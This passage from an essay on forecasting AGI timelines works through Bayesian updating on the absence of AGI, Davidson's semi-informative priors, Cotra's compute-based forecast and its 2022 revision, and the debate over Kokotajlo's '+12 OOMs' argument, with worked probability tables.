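If the post makes him certain that the inclination is strong, the left-hand percentages apply, and combining them with his own judgement about the ranges gives a 40% chance of an AC by 2030. If he becomes only 80% confident, because the test conditions may be partly responsible, the chance is 42%. His forecast rose from 45% to 46.5% with the coarse cells, but with the finer ones it falls, and by a larger amount. His view of Sol's true horizon is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the failure of rigidity.

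A forecaster can check for this failure before 2030. Before METR's next report, he writes down his probability of an AC by the end of 2030 given each range of the horizon. After the report, he answers the same questions again without consulting his notes. If his answers have moved noticeably, his cells were too coarse for that evidence. The probabilities he gave the ranges themselves are harder to score. METR would need longer tasks on which it could prevent cheating, and it would have to run them on a model that OpenAI may have replaced by then. Whether an AC arrives by the end of 2030 will settle the forecast, but that one outcome will provide little evidence about whether 42% or 46.5% was the better forecast.

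## No AGI so far: Tom Davidson's 2021 forecast

METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol was hard to interpret. The absence of AGI so far is much simpler evidence, at least for forecasters who agree on what counts as AGI, and it has an exact likelihood. The chance of reaching the end of 2029 without AGI is 0% if AGI was going to arrive in 2028 and 100% if it was going to arrive in 2035. The forecaster can therefore conditionalise, which here means removing the probabilities of dates that have passed and rescaling the rest to add up to 100%.

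The forecaster in the first section gave a 15% chance of AGI arriving in 2027–2029. If those years pass without AGI, he divides each remaining probability by 0.85.

| Arrival | At the end of 2026 | At the end of 2029, without AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2029 | 15% | – |
| 2030–2034 | 25% | 29.4% |
| 2035–2044 | 30% | 35.3% |
| 2045 or later | 20% | 23.5% |
| Never | 10% | 11.8% |

The median moves from spring 2038 to autumn 2040, although the forecaster has learned only that AI hasn't reached the milestone. Rescaling doesn't change the relative probabilities of the remaining dates, so anything the years without AGI imply about its difficulty must already be built into the shape of the old distribution.

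### A median that recedes every year

Someone whose predicted date for AGI moves back a year every year looks like a bad forecaster, but the same thing can happen to a forecaster who makes no mistake. Suppose the hazard is the same number h every year. Let T be the number of years until arrival. The probability of waiting more than t years is (1 − h) to the power t. After s years without AGI, the probability of waiting more than another t is

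$$P(T>s+t \mid T>s)=\frac{(1-h)^{s+t}}{(1-h)^{s}}=(1-h)^{t}$$

The s years already spent cancel out, so the remaining wait has the same distribution as it had at the start. Its median m solves (1 − h)^m = 1/2, which gives

$$m=\frac{\ln 2}{-\ln(1-h)}$$

With a hazard of 5% a year, the median wait m is 13.5 years. The median date for AGI is therefore mid-2040 as of the end of 2026, mid-2041 a year later, and mid-2050 after ten years without AGI. Each revision only removes the probability assigned to the years that have passed and rescales the rest.

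The forecaster also satisfies conservation of expected evidence. At the end of 2026, he gives AGI a 51.2% chance of arriving by the end of 2040. He puts a 5% chance on AGI arriving in 2027, which would raise this to 100%, and a 95% chance on it not arriving that year, which would lower it to 48.7%. The weighted average is 51.2%. The requirement doesn't apply to medians, so he can coherently be almost sure that his median will move later.

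The median moves later by less than a year each year if the hazard keeps rising, and by more than a year if it keeps falling. A falling hazard is natural for someone who doesn't know how hard the problem is, because each year without AGI is some evidence that it is hard.

### AI research as a series of trials

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, built a forecast on this kind of uncertainty for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He defines AGI as computer programs that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagines someone who has been isolated since 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that founded the field, and has heard only how much effort goes into AI research each year and that AGI does not yet exist. Davidson asks what this person should believe in 2021 about when AGI will arrive.

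Davidson treats each year of research as a trial that succeeds with probability p, which is unknown but the same every year. This assumption substitutes for the missing likelihood, because a failed year then has probability 1 − p, and n failed years in a row have probability (1 − p)^n. A forecaster may not know how probable the present state of AI would be if AGI were due in 2045, but can say that a failed year has a probability of 98% if p is 2%.

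The forecast needs four inputs:

- The first-trial probability, f, is the chance of success on the first trial, before anyone has seen a failure.
- The number of virtual successes, v, determines how firmly the forecaster holds to f. The higher it is, the less each failure lowers his estimate.
- The start date determines how many failures there have been.
- The definition of a trial can be a calendar year or some amount of research effort or computation.

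The term "virtual successes" comes from imagining that the forecaster had already seen some trials before the real ones began. Suppose v of these succeeded and w failed. Davidson describes the uncertainty about p with a Beta distribution, a standard family of curves on the numbers from 0 to 1, whose density is proportional to

$$p^{v-1}(1-p)^{w-1}$$

Its mean is v/(v + w). The chance of success on the first trial is the average value of p, so this mean is f. To update on n failures, the forecaster multiplies the density by their likelihood:

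$$p^{v-1}(1-p)^{w-1}\times(1-p)^{n}=p^{v-1}(1-p)^{w+n-1}$$

The result is another Beta distribution, with w + n failures in place of w. Its mean is the chance of success on the next trial:

$$\frac{v}{v+w+n}=\frac{1}{\frac{v+w}{v}+\frac{n}{v}}=\frac{1}{1/f+n/v}$$

If v is very large, n/v is negligible and the chance stays at f, which is the constant hazard again.

### The chance of AGI by 2036

For calendar-year trials starting in 1956, Davidson's central values are f = 1/300 and v = 1. There had been 64 failures by the end of 2020, so the chance of AGI in 2021 was 1/(300 + 64), or 0.27%. The chance of another failure was 363/364 in 2021, 364/365 in 2022 and so on. The chance of no AGI by the end of 2036 was therefore

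$$\frac{363}{364}\times\frac{364}{365}\times\cdots\times\frac{378}{379}=\frac{363}{379}\approx 95.8\%$$

That left a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036. If 2026 also ends without AGI, there will have been 70 failures, with ten years left, and the chance of AGI by 2036 will fall to 2.6% (1 − 369/379). Nearly all of the fall comes from having ten years left instead of sixteen. The chance for a single year drops only from 1/364 to 1/370, because six more failures are unsurprising if success in any one year was always unlikely.

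Deleting the probability on years that have passed and rescaling the rest gives the same answer. With these inputs, the 1956 forecast put 81.0% on arrival after 2026 and 2.14% on arrival in 2027–2036. Dividing 2.14 by 81.0 gives 2.6%. The trials therefore provide the shape of the distribution, with a hazard that starts at f and falls faster if v is small, but they don't change the rule for revising the forecast. With v = 1, the median arrival date moves two years later for each year that passes without AGI. The median wait was 299 years in 1956 and had grown to 363 years by the end of 2020.

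The result depends mostly on f:

| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036, seen from the end of 2020 | AGI by 2036, seen from the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 19.8% | 12.3% |
| 1/50 | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 0.9% |

Davidson chose f by comparing AGI with other projects. He listed 11 ambitious technologies that a scientific field had set out to build and then built, with a median completion time of 75 years. The list leaves out failed projects, so he took a 25% chance of success within 100 years as a cautious figure, which corresponds to f = 1/300. An unsolved mathematical conjecture has a chance of about 1/170 of being resolved in any given year. Researchers in 2020 were trying to build perhaps ten technologies of comparable importance, and if each had an f above 1/100, the expected number completed per decade would be implausibly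 high. He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100 and considers all the arguments for it fairly weak.

Davidson chose v by asking which update looks reasonable. If someone starts at 1/100 and sees 100 failures, their estimate falls to 1/1100 with v = 0.1, to 1/200 with v = 1 and to 1/110 with v = 10. He finds the first fall much too large and the last much too small. Users of Jeffrey's rule openly do something similar when they judge the final probability and use it to determine how strong the evidence was. Davidson also sometimes adjusted his inputs to get a chance of AGI by a given year that he found reasonable, so the forecast depends more on his prior opinion about AGI than is apparent from the formula.

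The start date matters less. Starting in 2000 instead of 1956 raises the estimate only from 4.2% to 4.8%. Starting in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have wanted to automate their work since then, gives 0.2%. That figure counts a year in ancient Egypt as much as one in the twentieth century. If Davidson weights the years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the millennia before 1956 amount to only 140 to 220 trials, and the estimate is about 3%.

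### Why Laplace's rule fails

Davidson started with Laplace's rule of succession, which corresponds to f = 1/2 and v = 1. Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen on each of the last N days. He treated every value of p as equally likely at first, which gives a probability of (N + 1)/(N + 2). The same prior gives a 1/(n + 2) chance of AGI in the next year after n failures, and a 20% chance by 2036 as of the end of 2020.

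The 50% for the first trial is too high. As Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out, it implies that the people at the Dartmouth workshop should have expected a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed so fast, and people knew that in 1956. The ten-year figure also depends on the arbitrary choice of trial length, falling to 83% with two-year trials and rising to 99% with monthly ones.

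With monthly trials, Laplace's rule still gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036, because after 64 years the failures far outnumber the virtual trials. This stability doesn't justify the rule, which counts only the record of failure as a reason for doubt. It therefore gives a building that has stood for a month even odds of collapsing within another month. Most buildings last much longer, and Davidson includes such knowledge by using a lower f.

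A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* objected that a "first trial" isn't clear-cut enough to have a sensible probability. This is right about the literal first year, 1957, but Davidson doesn't need anyone to have a view about that year. With v = 1, f = 1/300 is equivalent to a 25% chance of success in the first 100 years, which people can argue about. If he holds that figure fixed and makes the trials shorter, f shrinks and the forecast stays the same. The commenter also objected that success on the first trial has little to do with success on later ones. This is harder to answer because it conflicts with the assumption of a constant p.

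### Counting researchers and computation

Counting calendar years ignores how much work people do in each one, so Davidson tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years spent on AI so far. To convert f, he assumed that his calendar-year figures suit a field whose total effort grows by 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014. Total effort in AI had been growing at about 11% a year, so each calendar year held roughly two and a half times as many trials as in an ordinary field. The 64 failed years then count as about 159 years in an ordinary field, and the 16 years to 2036 as about 40. The chance of AGI by 2036 is 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%.

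Davidson also defined a trial as a 1% increase in the most computation anyone had used to develop an AI system. He expected the price of computation to fall by a factor of 100 by 2036, and spending on the largest training run to rise from about $4.6 million, for OpenAI's GPT-3, to between $100 million and $100 billion. With so many trials still to come, his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 was 15%. This was higher than under his other definitions partly because he gave half the weight to versions that leave out nearly all the earlier failures. Those versions start counting trials only when a system uses as much computation as a human brain would in two weeks.

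| Definition of a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computation | 2% | 15% | 25% |

One of the compute-based versions applies plain deletion to amounts of computation instead of dates. Davidson spread 80% of the probability evenly over the 20 factors of ten between the computation a human brain does in two weeks and the computation done over all of evolution (an estimate from Ajeya Cotra's compute-based forecast). Each factor of ten got 4%. Developers had already covered 2.7 of them without reaching AGI, so he deleted those and rescaled the others to about 4.5% each. If developers cover another 3.3 by 2036, the chance of AGI by then is 15%, and if they cover another 6.3, it is 28%.

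To combine the approaches, Davidson gave each definition of a trial a weight of 30% and the possibility that AGI is impossible a weight of 10%. He then revised the weights according to how probable each approach made the failures up to 2020. For example, 64 failed calendar years had a probability of 12% if f was 1/10 and 61% if f was 1/100, so equal weights on these two values become 17% and 83%. His central estimate of the probability of AGI was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave between 1% and 18% by 2036.

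Keeping the weights fixed would be incoherent, as Davidson shows with a button that either makes a sound on half of all presses or never makes one. Someone who gives each possibility 50% and never revises this puts the probability of a sound at 25% before each press, which implies a 58% chance of at least one sound in three presses. But that chance can't exceed 50%, because he also believes there is a 50% chance that the button never makes a sound.

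### Years of progress that count as failures

A trial has only two outcomes, AGI or no AGI. If each trial is a year, a year without AGI adds one to n whether AI systems improved enormously, with rapidly growing time horizons, or nobody made any progress. If trials are increases in computation, a year without AGI counts as more failures when computation grows rapidly than when it grows slowly.

Ignoring the capability gains doesn't affect the update if they are equally probable whatever p is. But suppose that large gains in a year without AGI are twice as probable if p is 1/50 as if it is 1/500. The failure alone gives a Bayes factor for 1/50 over 1/500 of 0.98/0.998, or about 0.98, which is slight evidence that AGI is hard. Including the gains raises the factor to about 1.96, which is evidence that AGI is easier. Nobody knows whether "twice" is right, so the likelihood needed for the update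 is still missing.

The omission can also make the forecast too high. In early 2021, AI systems could not run a company or do scientific research, yet with calendar-year trials, AGI was more likely to arrive in 2021 than in any later year. Davidson acknowledges that his near-term probabilities are too high for this reason. He suggests that anyone who can rule out AGI by 2025 should count those years as failures in advance, which lowers his central estimate for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%.

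He also tried models in which AGI requires several separate achievements, so that success in the first few years is almost impossible. Holding the chance of AGI within 100 years fixed, he found that the calendar-year estimate for 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with 100. The differences are small because these models include no information about how many achievements remain, which might be only one. Knowing the number could change the estimate a lot. Under Laplace's rule, a single remaining achievement has a 20% chance of happening by 2036. If three independent ones remain and researchers have been attempting them all since 1956, the chance is 20% cubed, or 0.8%. The current abilities of AI systems could therefore matter more than any of Davidson's four inputs.

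### The 2021 estimates and later evidence

Davidson meant his 8% as a starting point to be adjusted for other evidence. Since 2025 ended without AGI, 4.6% is now the better starting point. A forecaster who starts from 4.6% and gives 50% to AGI by 2036 must regard his other evidence as about 21 times as probable if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't. Five years of capability gains might justify that factor, but he should be able to say which gains do, and why they would have been so unlikely if AGI were further off.

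Some later forecasts are even further from Davidson's. According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Anthropic wrote in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027. These systems would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. At the end of 2025, Davidson's calendar-year formula gave AGI about a 0.5% chance of arriving in 2026 or 2027. The milestones differ, but hardly enough to explain the gap. Redwood's post is sceptical of Anthropic's date.

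Greenblatt's August 2025 revision drew on that year's benchmark results and time horizons, the kind of evidence that Davidson left out. He wrote for Redwood Research that most routes to full AI R&D automation before 2028 now involved a fairly large breakthrough that would depart from the existing trend.

Davidson considers his method less useful when people can measure how far a project has come, as they can with the number of transistors on a chip. METR's time horizon is an attempt at such a measure for AI, though nobody knows what horizon would amount to AGI. Forecasters in 2026 therefore have more reason to rely on evidence about capabilities than Davidson did in 2021.

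Davidson's method can be tested before 2036. He proposed listing the developments that people in 1920 thought would be most important in the twentieth century, and checking whether his method would have given them well-calibrated probabilities. This would test how well comparisons with other projects work for choosing f, but not whether AGI is similar enough to those projects for the comparison to hold.

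## An argument as evidence: compute estimates by Cotra and Kokotajlo

Davidson could make his forecast without any view on how to build AGI. In a 2020 report known as Biological Anchors, his Open Philanthropy colleague Ajeya Cotra instead estimated how much computation developers would need to train transformative AI, and when they could afford that much. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Some of the most important challenges to her forecast offered arguments but no new observations, and her own 2022 revision also came largely from arguments.

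### From computation to dates

Cotra measured computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. OpenAI's GPT-3, the most advanced system of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) explains that Cotra made several guesses at how much computation it would take to train transformative AI. One started from the computation a human brain does, and another from all the computation done by animal brains over evolutionary history. Her weighted average of these guesses was a probability distribution with a median of roughly 10³⁵ FLOP, twelve orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more than GPT-3 took.

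That distribution assumed the methods of 2020. To get dates from it, Cotra projected how much developers would spend on their largest training run, how much computation a dollar would buy, and how far better algorithms would reduce the amount needed. Let R be the computation required with 2020 methods. For a year Y, let S be the spending in dollars, H the FLOP per dollar and A the gain from algorithms since 2020. Then

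$$P(\text{arrival by } Y) = P\big(R \le S(Y)\times H(Y)\times A(Y)\big)$$

Suppose that in some year a developer can spend $10 billion, a dollar buys 10¹⁹ FLOP and algorithms are ten times as efficient as in 2020. The product is 10³⁰ FLOP, so the probability of arrival by that year is the probability that 10³⁰ FLOP or less is enough. Strictly, this is the probability that training is affordable by then, and a developer would still have to do it. In 2020, Cotra forecast a probability of about 15% by 2036 and 50% by 2050.

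### Twelve more orders of magnitude

Daniel Kokotajlo, later of the AI Futures Project, tried different settings in Cotra's model and found that the distribution of R accounted for most of the gap between her dates and his. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), he turned this disagreement into a thought experiment in which a fairy makes every computer a trillion times faster in 2016, with memory and bandwidth to match. He asks what AI developers would build over the next five years, and how likely it is that some of it would be transformative.

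He describes five projects:

- "OmegaStar" is a game-playing network the size of a human brain, trained on tens of thousands of video games and the text of the internet.
- "Amp(GPT-7)" is a giant language model organised into bureaucracies, in which some copies divide up tasks and others carry them out. Developers breed the bureaucracies that perform best.
- "Crystal Nights" repeats evolution in a simulated world. Cotra had estimated that this would take 10⁴¹ FLOP, so the developers would need to be a million times more efficient than nature.
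- "Skunkworks" searches automatically through engineering designs and tests them in detailed simulations.
- "Neuromorph" simulates networks modelled on a scanned brain and adjusts them until one behaves intelligently.

Kokotajlo thought each of these would probably produce something transformative. He gave a 90% chance that at least one project of some kind would succeed. Based on his reasoning alone he would have said 99%, but he lowered it to allow for unknown problems and other people's judgement. Cotra's distribution implied about 50%.

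Kokotajlo calculated that someone who answers 80% should expect transformative AI around 2040 instead of 2050, all else equal. "All else equal" here means updating by Jeffrey's rule, which multiplies the probability of each compute requirement at or below 10³⁵ FLOP by 80/50, or 1.6. The probability of arrival by any date up to 2050 rises by the same factor. The new median is therefore the date by which Cotra originally gave a 31% probability of arrival. Linear interpolation between her figures for 2036 and 2050 puts that date at 2042, close to Kokotajlo's. Answering 90% instead moves the median only to 2041.

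### Learning what follows from old facts

Kokotajlo reported no experiment and argued mostly from facts that a reader who knew the AI research of 2020 already had. A perfect Bayesian would already have drawn his conclusion. The philosopher Clark Glymour described a related difficulty in *Theory and Evidence* (1980). Astronomers had known since the nineteenth century that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity implies the right amount, and physicists counted this strongly in its favour. But they were already certain of the orbit, and conditionalising on something with a probability of 1 doesn't change any other probabilities.

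Daniel Garber replied in 1983 that the physicists had learned that the theory implies the orbit. Standard probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1 from the start, so Garber relaxed that requirement. He treated "the theory implies the orbit" as a separate statement that a person can be unsure about. He required only that anyone certain of both the theory and the implication also be certain of the orbit. A person who discovers the implication can then conditionalise on it. Garber showed that this can raise the probability of the theory, but not that it must.

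A reader of Kokotajlo's essay might learn that "someone can describe several projects that would probably work with 10³⁵ FLOP, and I can't find a serious flaw in them". Suppose the reader starts at 50% that twelve orders of magnitude more compute would be enough, and thinks such an essay is 80% likely if it would be and 20% likely if it wouldn't. The Bayes factor is then 4, and the reader moves to 80%. But the reader may think that a clever writer could make a trillionfold increase sound sufficient in either case. With likelihoods of 80% and 60%, the reader moves only to 57%. Garber's approach makes it possible to learn from an argument, but it doesn't make the likelihoods any easier to estimate.

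The comparison with Mercury also makes the essay look stronger than it is. A physicist can check Einstein's derivation line by line, whereas Kokotajlo called his scenarios an intuition pump. When he wrote the essay, he couldn't think of any plausible way for all the projects to fail. After talking to people who disagreed, he listed some, including the possibility that the steady gains from larger models would level off. Readers who moved to 90% because they knew of no objection should move partway back when they hear one.

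### Where the probability should go

Joe Collman, Jérémy Perret and a third reviewer discussed the essay in *Review of Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*. They thought it supported early dates only if developers could soon get twelve more orders of magnitude of compute, which they considered unlikely. Kokotajlo replied that he didn't expect that either. He argued that if twelve would very probably be enough, that makes it more likely that six would be enough too, and developers might gain six fairly soon.

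One reviewer then admitted that he had misread Kokotajlo, who had written that most of the probability should lie "by" the 10³⁵ mark, not "at" it. The reviewer still saw no reason to change his view about six orders of magnitude. He argued that if someone explains how to make a product for a trillion dollars, that is no reason to think it could be made for a million.

Kokotajlo answered with an analogy. Suppose you have no idea whether a planned bridge will need a hundred tons of steel or a billion, and you learn that the longest bridge in the world took 450,000. You rule out the largest amounts and spread their probability over all the remaining amounts, not just those slightly below 450,000, so a thousand tons also becomes more likely.

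An example with invented numbers illustrates the disagreement. Suppose a reader of the essay halves his probability that transformative AI needs at least 13 more orders of magnitude of compute.

| Orders of magnitude needed beyond 2020 | Before | Spread in proportion | Moved to the range just below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| 7–12 | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| 13 or more | 40% | 20% | 20% |

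Both revisions are coherent, but only spreading the added probability in proportion satisfies rigidity within "12 or less", because it keeps 0–6 at half of the cell. Putting all the added probability in 7–12 reduces the share of 0–6 to 37.5%, which is equivalent to assuming the essay is 5/3 times as probable if 7–12 are needed as if 0–6 are.

A commenter on the review used two coins to show that rigidity doesn't always hold. You score 1 if the first coin lands heads, 2 if it lands tails and the second lands heads, and 3 if both land tails. The scores have probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%. You then see that the second coin landed heads, which rules out a 3. Rescaling gives 67% for a score of 1, but the right answer is 50%, because the coins are independent. Kokotajlo pointed out that seeing heads also rules out half the ways of scoring 1, so deleting and rescaling still gives the right answer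 if you apply it to finer possibilities.

He then reconstructed the commenter's view of AI in the same way. If researchers soon have important new ideas, 0–6 orders of magnitude will be enough. If they don't, but current methods keep improving with scale, 7–12 will be enough. If neither happens, AI will need 13 or more. Suppose new ideas have a 30% chance, independent of whether current methods scale. A reader of the essay raises his probability that current methods scale from 43% to 71% and applies Jeffrey's rule to that question.

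| New ideas soon | Current methods scale | Orders needed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0–6 | 12.9% | 21.4% |
| Yes | No | 0–6 | 17.1% | 8.6% |
| No | Yes | 7–12 | 30% | 50% |
| No | No | 13 or more | 40% | 20% |

The result is 30%, 50% and 20%, which is the commenter's answer. So both sides can claim to follow Jeffrey's rule. One applies it to whether twelve orders of magnitude are enough, and the other to whether current methods scale.

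Kokotajlo agreed that this made sense but thought the distinctions were too sharp, because current methods might succeed after only a few more orders of magnitude of compute. Suppose the starting totals are still 30%, 30% and 40%, but a third of the cases in which methods scale without new ideas need only 0–6 more orders of magnitude. Halving the 40% then gives 37%, 43% and 20%, which is between the two original answers.

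He also objected to distributions that put most of their probability just below twelve orders of magnitude. Someone with 80% on "12 or less" but only 20% on "6 or less" must have 60% on 7–12, which makes them far more confident in 11 than in 13. He argued that nobody knows enough about AI to justify such a sharp drop. His scenarios would work almost as well with 11 orders of magnitude or 10, so they should also lower the probability of needing the full twelve. The reviewer replied that if a trillion times more computation isn't enough, the obstacle is probably fundamental and another factor of ten won't help. That may explain why so little probability lies just above twelve, but it doesn't justify putting so much just below it.

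The commenter came to think that the correct figure for the lower range is between full rescaling and no change, which seems right. His low-end probability rested mostly on surprising combinations of techniques, and Kokotajlo's scenarios had little bearing on those. Other readers may have based their low-end probabilities on current methods scaling unusually well, and the essay was relevant to any who did.

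The choice matters more for early dates than for the median. If probability is uniform within each range, the median falls from 10 orders of magnitude to 7.5 with proportional spreading and to 8.4 with the alternative. The probability that six orders of magnitude will be enough, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly the probability of transformative AI by 2030, differs by ten percentage points.

### Cotra's revision in 2022

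Two years after her report, Cotra published new personal estimates.

| Transformative AI by | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | – | 15% |
| 2036 | 15% | 35% |
| 2040 | – | 50% |
| 2050 | 50% | 60% |

Her most important reason was that she now thought AI could be transformative with fewer abilities. She had assumed that it would need to do nearly everything a remote worker can do, especially in science. She came to think that automating most of machine-learning research would be enough, because the resulting AI systems would soon automate the rest. For example, if the field would otherwise need ten more years to produce an AI scientist, AI systems that made its research ten times faster would reduce that to one year.

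The lower bar also changed her view of training. Cotra had expected AI to need practice at learning difficult new skills from scratch, which would require a huge amount of computation because each training task would take as long as a person needs to learn the skill. An AI that writes machine-learning code might not need that ability, so she gave more weight to the possibility that scaling up language models to about the size of a brain would be enough. She also expected profits from early AI products to pay for faster research, and she corrected her estimate of how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, which had been nearly ten times too low.

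Observations of AI progress contributed less to Cotra's update. Larger AI models had continued to improve, but this raised her confidence only modestly, because her original forecast already gave an 80% chance that scaling the methods of 2020 would eventually work. Progress on some benchmarks had been much faster than forecasters predicted. She counted this in favour of earlier dates but was unsure how much weight to give it.

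Cotra calculated that moving her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35% implied a Bayes factor of about 3 for everything she had seen and thought since 2020. This included "logical updates", the kind of learning that Garber tried to accommodate. She derived the factor from her new probability, so it isn't independent evidence for that probability. Her lower bar for "transformative" also makes the factor harder to interpret. If the term refers to an effect on the world, she had learned something about which systems would have that effect, but if it refers to a set of abilities, she had partly changed the event she was forecasting.

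Between 2020 and 2022, Cotra's probability that transformative AI would arrive between 2036 and 2050 fell from 35% to 25%, and her probability that it would arrive after 2050 or never fell from 50% to 40%. The new probabilities are 0.71 and 0.80 times the old ones. Taken as evidence about a fixed event, her reasons were therefore slightly less probable if transformative AI arrives in 2036–2050 than if it arrives later or never. This is coherent but odd, since her reasons mostly favour early arrival. Part of the explanation may be that several of them move every possible arrival date earlier, which shifts some probability out of the 2036–2050 range as well as some into it.

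One finding, however, pushed Cotra toward later dates. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla paper showed that developers could get better performance from the same computation by training smaller models on more data. Cotra's method set the model's size by comparison with the brain, and training a model of that size on more data takes more computation. A reader found it strange that a way to train AI with less computation should make AI seem further off. Another explained that the same finding favours earlier dates if one fixes the level of performance instead of the model's size. The first reader's complaint seems justified, because there was little reason to think that AI must be as large as a brain.

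Cotra disclosed pressures on her judgement in both directions. A large revision might make people doubt that her original forecast had been reasonable, which gave her a motive to revise too little. But most of her friends expected AI soon, and she had heard constant criticism that her dates were too late and almost none that they were too early.

### Checking the forecast by its hazards

Readers checked Cotra's 2022 forecast without using likelihoods. They calculated what her cumulative probabilities implied for each period, using figures that included the roughly 10% by 2026 she mentioned in passing. The calculations below assume a constant hazard within each period.

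| Period | Probability added | Points per year | Chance in period if none before | Hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2026 | 10% | 2.5 | 10% | 2.6% |
| 2026–2030 | 5% | 1.25 | 5.6% | 1.4% |
| 2030–2036 | 20% | 3.3 | 23.5% | 4.4% |
| 2036–2040 | 15% | 3.75 | 23.1% | 6.3% |
| 2040–2050 | 10% | 1.0 | 20% | 2.2% |

The yearly probability halves in the late 2020s and then nearly triples. Nothing in Cotra's reasoning explained this dip. One reader proposed lowering the 2026 figure to 5%, and another proposed moving the 10% to 2027 or 2028. Cotra agreed that 10% by 2026 looked a bit high, but added that such intuitions could change from day to day. Someone else suggested that an early bump might make sense if the rapid growth in computation was about to end.

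The reader who proposed 5% for 2026 also thought 23% was quite high for 2036–2040 if transformative AI had not arrived by 2036. Others were more troubled by the drop after 2040. One said that if it had not arrived by 2040, he would give the next ten years much more than 20%.

Cotra defended the drop by pointing to spending. Developers could increase their budgets quickly while these were still small, but by the 2040s or 2050s they would be spending tens of billions of dollars on training and couldn't keep increasing it as fast. Growth in computation would then slow, and the hazard should fall. A reader replied that such a sharp drop would require her to be very sure that the slowdown would come around 2040. Someone who thinks it could come in 2035 or 2050 should average over those dates, which gives a smoother curve. This is a good objection, and the problem is hard to notice from the cumulative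 figures alone.

The median is also unstable because the forecast gives little probability to each year after 2040. Suppose someone who held Cotra's 2022 forecast reaches the end of 2026, four years later, without seeing transformative AI or learning anything else. Removing the 10% assigned to arrival by then and rescaling the rest moves the median five years, from 2040 to 2045, when the original cumulative probability reached 55%.

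### Later forecasts and the growth in computation

Cotra moved her forecast earlier. In a later comment, she put her 25th percentile at around 2028 and her median at 2031 or 2032, though for a milestone well short of transformative AI. In her 2020 model, transformative AI had about a 5% chance of arriving by 2028 and 10% by 2032.

In January 2026, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI research and development would be almost fully automated by the end of the year. By this she meant that the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and progress would slow by less than 25%, a looser standard than the one behind Greenblatt's 5% estimate. She also gave a 5% chance that AI would outperform the top human experts in every field by then. Her median forecast for METR's longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours.

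By March that median already looked too low to her. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) Cotra, by then working at METR, noted that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours in February, and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December. Yet she kept her 10% for automated AI research. Other forecasters had persuaded her in the meantime that 10% was a bit high, and the new evidence made it seem right again, so the two published figures don't show that her view had changed in between.

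Cotra still thought automation was much more likely within three to five years than in 2026, because AI systems lacked research judgement and creativity. She revisited her other predictions in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). In January she had predicted that AI probably couldn't write a paper for a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer she thought this prediction had failed, though the case was less clear on closer inspection.

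The largest error in the 2020 forecast was in the growth of effective computation, which is the product of S, H and A in the formula above, not in the distribution that Kokotajlo had challenged. John Crox compared the expected and actual growth using data from Epoch AI, as reported in Astral Codex Ten. Cotra had expected effective computation to grow about 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. Growing by twelve orders of magnitude takes almost 22 years at a steady 3.6-fold a year, but less than 12 years at 10.7-fold.

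Most of the error came from underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra relied mainly on a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, about 30% a year, and warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Algorithmic efficiency in frontier AI roughly tripled each year. Hardly any of the dispute about twelve orders of magnitude concerned this input, although correcting it alone would have brought her forecast close to those common in 2026.

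The faster growth is also a weak test of that dispute. If effective computation has grown 10.7-fold a year since 2020, developers have now gained slightly more than six orders of magnitude, and transformative AI has not arrived. In the invented example, the reader who spread the probability in proportion gave this outcome a 60% chance, and the reader who moved it to the range just below gave it 70%. The Bayes factor between them is 7/6, too small to settle the dispute. After ruling out the 0–6 range, the first reader gives a 67% chance that transformative AI requires a gain of no more than twelve orders of magnitude, and the second gives 71%.

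## Revising through an earlier milestone: Ryan Greenblatt in 2025 and 2026

Cotra derived her dates from the growth of computation, while Ryan Greenblatt based his forecast on an earlier milestone that AI would probably pass before full AI R&D automation. In a post for Redwood Research on 20 August 2025, he lowered his probability of full automation by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from about 50% to 45%. About six months later, he raised the probability for the start of 2029 to perhaps 26%.

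At the start of 2025, Greenblatt thought very fast progress was quite plausible that year, especially on programming tasks that a computer can check. He thought AI companies could do far more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, and that their largest training runs might start to work well. This could have led to an eight-hour time horizon by August, near-perfect scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, and perhaps 75–80% on Cybench, a set of security exercises.

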